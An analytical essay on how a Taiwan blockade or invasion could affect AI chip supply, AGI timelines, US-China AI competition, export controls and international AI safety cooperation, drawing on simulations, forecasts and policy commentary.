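A forecaster should not add the risks of a blockade and an invasion, because a blockade could be the first stage of an invasion. The two would also do different amounts of damage. Exports could resume once a blockade ended, so a blockade might only slightly reduce the chance of AGI by the chosen date. If a blockade had a 20% chance of happening and reduced the chance of AGI by that date from 70% to 60%, it would lower the overall forecast by only two percentage points. An invasion could easily lower it more, even if it were less likely.

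### How closely progress follows compute

The 30% in the example depends on how much AI progress would slow down with fewer chips, which is the hardest question. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post from 2025, tried two answers in a simple simulation. In one, a company's monthly progress is proportional to its compute, so a quarter of the compute gives a quarter of the progress. In the other, progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so a quarter of the compute gives half the progress. The post bases the square-root rule loosely on AI 2027's estimate that about half of past progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms.

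In the earlier example, a war cuts yearly compute growth from 2.5-fold to 15% of the starting stock. If that war starts now and AGI arrives once total progress reaches a fixed amount, the two rules give very different delays.

| When AGI would arrive without a war | Delay if progress is proportional to compute | Delay if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
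| In 2 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| In 3 years | 6.4 years | 2.4 years |

The bottom row is too pessimistic because it assumes that chip production never recovers. The table also shows a second reason why war matters less when AGI is close. A war is less likely to start before AGI arrives, and if it does, it has fewer months to hold back new chips. If AGI is a year away, even the proportional rule gives a delay of only six months.

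The simulation is about which country would lead. It starts in May 2025 with AI 2027's two fictional companies. The American company has about nine times as much compute as the Chinese one, but its compute grows 3.4-fold a year while the Chinese company's grows fivefold. China invades Taiwan in either March or November 2026, which cuts the American company's supply of new compute by a factor of 18. The US government then gives the American company its domestic rivals' compute, multiplying its stock by 2.5. In the version with espionage, the Chinese company steals the American model in January 2027 and catches up completely.

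Under the square-root rule, the American company stays ahead if nobody steals its model. If China steals it, the American lead shrinks to three months if the invasion happens in March, or eight months if it happens in November. Under the proportional rule, the Chinese company catches up in total computing done 37 months from the start with a March invasion, or 41 months with a November one.

These results are weak evidence about a real war. The post says an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only the American company's supply and lets Chinese compute keep growing fivefold a year. That assumption accounts for much of the Chinese catch-up. The starting numbers come from a fictional scenario, and both invasion dates have passed.

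The merger is a more useful idea because it shows that the leading company could gain compute even while the world's supply had almost stopped. Taking over its rivals' chips would, by the simulation's estimate, increase its compute 2.5-fold, as much as a normal year of growth in the earlier example. It could do this only once, and the other companies would have to stop most of their work.

The post suggests that the square-root rule fits the period when people do most AI research, and the proportional rule the period when AI does it, because the number of AI researchers then depends on how many chips are available to run them. If so, each lost chip would slow progress more as AI took over more of the research. A shorter wait for AGI also gives a war less time to start and do damage, which works in the opposite direction. A forecaster who expects an automated coder in 2028 should therefore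 give a low probability to war coming first, but should not assume that the closeness of AGI would make a war in 2027 harmless.

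## Whether AI competition protects Taiwan or endangers it

Competition in AI could change the odds of a Taiwan war, which forecasters usually take as given. Addison argues that dependence on Taiwan's electronics restrains China and gives other countries a reason to come to Taiwan's aid. Since 2025, several writers have argued that in the AI race, American dependence on Taiwan also gives China a reason to attack.

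### The case that the shield has become a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, set out the argument in most detail. It has four steps:

1. Export controls keep Taiwan's best chips out of China, so China loses less if their production stops.
2. The American lead in AI rests largely on those same chips.
3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is about to gain an AI advantage they can't match.
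4. They could then slow American AI by cutting off the chips, as long as the United States has no other large supplier.

An attack might therefore serve two aims at once, unification and a more even AI race.

Ben Thompson had reached a similar conclusion that February in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He argued that China had been wise to wait, because its military and industrial advantages grew every year. But waiting becomes the riskier choice, he argued, if the United States is about to develop AI that matters in war and China is cut off from it.

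Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026 that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. He argued that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board".

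Missile strikes would be much easier than an amphibious landing, but they would start a war, wreck an industry that Beijing hopes to govern and leave Taiwan outside Beijing's control. The argument that AI competition endangers Taiwan fits a quarantine better, because China could choose to hold up only American orders.

### How well the argument holds up

China gets few of Taiwan's best chips. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, against 74% for the United States. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China was short of computing power, and the AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it didn't have enough. Export controls have thus reduced what China's AI companies would lose in a blockade of Taiwan. But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a larger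 share of its output in a blockade than the United States would.

American dependence on Taiwan is easier to show. Sherry Hsiao writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip. Yet the United States would enter a war over Taiwan with its lead in installed chips intact, so China would gain only if its chip production then grew faster than America's for several years.

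It is much less clear that Chinese leaders expect a decisive American advantage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that outsiders can't tell whether Xi Jinping thinks AGI is close. Beijing may regard talk of AGI as hype, since it seems more interested in putting AI into robots and other products. Hsiao adds that Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to narrow the American lead, which most observers already measured in months. A government whose companies are only a few months behind has little reason to start a war for fear that the gap will become insurmountable. That could change if progress came to depend more on the number of chips, because China is much further behind in chips than in models.

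China's motive to attack also depends on when it expects AGI. If AGI were a year away, a war would delay it by six months or less, according to the simple calculation in the previous section, which is a small gain for such a risk. If it were fifteen years away, new American plants might make the attack pointless, and China might have caught up anyway. The motive is strongest if Beijing expects decisive AI within perhaps two to five years and trusts its forecast enough to act on it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that this period is already tense. Xi has ordered the military to be able to invade by 2027, a Communist Party congress follows late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. None of this means that Beijing has decided to attack.

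Hsiao mainly makes the familiar objection that politics matters more than chips, and she thinks AI has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. As evidence, she cites a proposal by Chinese regulators to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. If Beijing wanted Taiwan for its fabs, it would be unlikely to push Chinese companies to stop relying on them.

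This is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC. It is weaker evidence against the idea that China would attack to deny TSMC's chips to the United States, because a country that no longer uses TSMC loses less by destroying it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that political motives matter most, and claim only that AI gives Beijing an additional reason to attack.

The remaining objection is that war would be very damaging to China even if chips didn't matter. The German Marshall Fund thinks that an invasion or blockade is neither imminent nor inevitable because Xi would be risking so much, and that Beijing would rather coerce Taiwan into unification without open fighting. China also has a weak property market, high youth unemployment and a military with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals. Export controls remove none of these reasons for caution.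 Those reasons would deter a leader who saw AI as one technology among many, but might not deter one who thought that losing the AI race meant permanent subordination to the United States.

### The case that AI strengthens the shield

The same dependence could make an American rescue more likely. In May 2026 the Stimson Center argued that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a larger interest in Taiwan's security. It pointed to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, and to a trade agreement in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argued that a country that wants to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the factories the race depends on.

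Taiwan's government is making this case itself. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the island was "indispensable" to American AI. China Money Network reported that the State Department responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and welcoming TSMC's investment. Taiwan has endorsed the principles of Pax Silica but is not among its 25 signatories. Washington clearly values the chips, but its response fell far short of a promise to fight for Taiwan.

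A larger American stake also deters an attempt to take over Taiwan better than an attack meant only to cut off the chip supply. American forces could defeat a takeover, but they might arrive too late to keep the fabs open. The United States could then punish China but not restore the supply, though fear of punishment might still be enough to deter Beijing.

Goldstein worries that the rescue argument will persuade Washington. He welcomes TSMC's American plants, which should in theory make the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers in a crisis. But he fears the investment will come to look like "a large bribe" to make the country fight for interests he considers secondary for most Americans. Brookings (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The US government conceded in its 2025 security strategy that American forces cannot maintain deterrence in the region without help from allies.

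Goldstein asks whether the United States should fight for chips, while Stimson asks whether needing them makes it more likely to fight. If Washington took Goldstein's advice not to fight for them, and Beijing was convinced that it had, the United States would be less likely to enter a war, but China would have less reason to avoid starting one.

Faith in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, according to Defense Priorities. David Feith, a former White House official who is much more supportive of defending Taiwan, also told a Taipei forum that underinvestment in defence was a serious risk, the Taipei Times reported.

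### Export controls

Governments can influence these incentives mainly through what they let China buy and where they encourage companies to build fabs. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, though nobody has measured these effects.

| Policy | Chinese restraint | American rescue | China's incentive to stop the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on selling AI chips to China | Weaker | Little direct effect | Stronger if the American lead grows |
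| Selling China chips but not chipmaking tools | Stronger if China buys them | Little direct effect | Weaker |
| Taiwan's own limits on sales to China | Weaker | Perhaps slightly stronger | Stronger |
| Moving production to the United States | Little direct effect | Weaker once the plants can do without Taiwan | Stronger during the move, weaker afterwards |

The United States both eased and tightened restrictions on China's access to AI computing power in 2026. In January the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and it later cleared about ten Chinese buyers. In November it tightened the rules on computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre they know will provide more than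 a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer is American. The new rule leaves Chinese companies that rent Taiwan-made chips in those countries with less to lose from a war.

Taiwan is planning its own controls on AI chip exports. In June, selling AI chips to China without American permission was not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), so prosecutors who detained suspected smugglers in May had to charge them with falsifying documents. Officials were considering limits on sales to all customers in China instead of a blacklist of named companies such as Huawei. By November, the economy ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls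 to foreign goods made with American technology, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. Violators could face five-year prison terms under the proposal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

These measures would close a smuggling route and please Washington. They would also give Taipei a more active role in keeping chips from China, and The Straits Times expected Beijing to respond.

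Thompson would do nearly the opposite. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei make its own at TSMC, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools. China would then depend on Taiwan again and have more to lose by attacking it. But China would also get much more computing power, which Amodei objects to. Thompson later conceded in Stratechery that ending the chip ban might be a mistake.

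The plan also needs China's cooperation. If Beijing stops its companies from using TSMC, an American offer to let them back in will change little. Beijing also has reason to distrust such an offer. Pham and Scholten draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that trade discourages war only when leaders expect it to continue. After a year in which Washington loosened one set of controls and tightened another, Chinese leaders could reasonably expect to lose any access they regained.

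Pham and Scholten make a narrower proposal, to limit controls to technology with direct military uses and give them expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They admit this makes most sense if the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years might prefer to keep the technological lead, especially if China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030, as estimates cited by Pham and Scholten suggest.

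### Moving production to the United States

If the United States could make and package its own AI chips, China would have little reason to attack Taiwan's fabs. The transition to that point is the dangerous period. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. If Beijing believes that stopping Taiwan's chips will hurt American AI much less after that, it would have to launch any attack meant to slow American AI before then.

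How long the danger lasts depends on how fast the American plants open, and official targets are optimistic. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of his term in January 2029. Trump has spoken of 50% of chip manufacturing. Taiwan has said that moving 40% of its capacity is impossible, and the Stimson Center thinks American plants are unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future.

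TSMC is also unlikely to add capacity quickly. It planned to spend $52–56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, but C.C. Wei told investors that the money would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. Thompson doubts that chip buyers will pay for protection against a war that may never happen. He thinks the sales they are already losing to TSMC's capacity shortage are more likely to make them help Samsung and Intel become real alternatives. That would make American supply safer as a side effect.

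The Arizona plants' effect on whether the United States would come to Taiwan's aid will probably change over time. For now the plants rely on Taiwan, so American investment is tied to the island's safety, which is the entanglement Goldstein fears. Pham and Scholten warn that this tie will weaken once the plants can run without Taiwan. They would accept TSMC fabs in Arizona as a hedge, but would leave the rest of the supply chain spread among allies so that no country could easily do without the others.

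Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told the Taipei forum that fears of a hollowed-out Taiwan were misplaced, because its chip industry had never done better. If he is right, then for years to come the United States will have reasons to defend Taiwan and China will have an incentive to cut off the chip supply.

### A wartime shortage and AI governance

Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to slow its development. A war over Taiwan might do that, but the result would be very different from an agreed slowdown. Under an agreement, the United States and China would accept limits, check that the other kept to them, and use the time to make AI safer. In a war, each would get as much as it could from the chips it already had, and safety researchers would have to compete with the armed forces for computing power.

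*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what might happen if leaders first took AGI seriously during a war. The author expects attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government AI projects and even assassinations, with little room for safety research or coordination. The author also thinks the two countries might sabotage each other so badly that AGI arrived much later, but calls all of this mostly speculation. Still, any war between the two leading AI powers would probably make both more secretive, and outside checks on their AI would then be much harder.

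War would probably also end the talks that could lead to an agreement on AI. Hsiao reports that in May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed that AI safety measures were important, and that they planned their first official dialogue on AI for September.

McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, try to put a number on this lost cooperation. They estimate that an invasion would add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of an AI or biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. McGuire, who did the analysis, forecasts conflicts as a hobby and says openly that he made up some of the numbers. He starts from a total risk of 10%, made up of 7% from AI and 3% from biology, by averaging the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. He then assumes that:

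- people could prevent 40% of this risk;
- 75% of that prevention would have to come through international coordination;
- 65% of that coordination depends on the United States and China working together;
- an invasion would reduce the prospects for such cooperation by 33%.

Multiplying these gives:

10% × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.33 = 0.64%

The starting figure is a compromise between the experts, who put AI risk at 12%, and the superforecasters, who put it at 2%. Using the experts' numbers for both AI and biology gives an answer of about 0.9 points, and using the superforecasters' gives about 0.4. No data support the four assumptions. McGuire's closest precedent is the breakdown of American and Russian cooperation on the New START nuclear treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.

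The post adds the 0.6 points to a separate 0.9% risk of nuclear war, for a total of 1.5 points. But the nuclear figure already includes a 37% chance of an invasion, while the AI and biological figure assumes one happens. Applying the same 37% to the AI and biological figure reduces it to about 0.24 points.

The estimate also covers only lost cooperation. It leaves out any wartime race to build AI or biological weapons, which would raise the risk, and any benefit from slower AI progress, which would lower it. If a chip shortage gave researchers enough time to reduce AI risk from 7% to about 6.4%, that alone would cancel the estimated increase.
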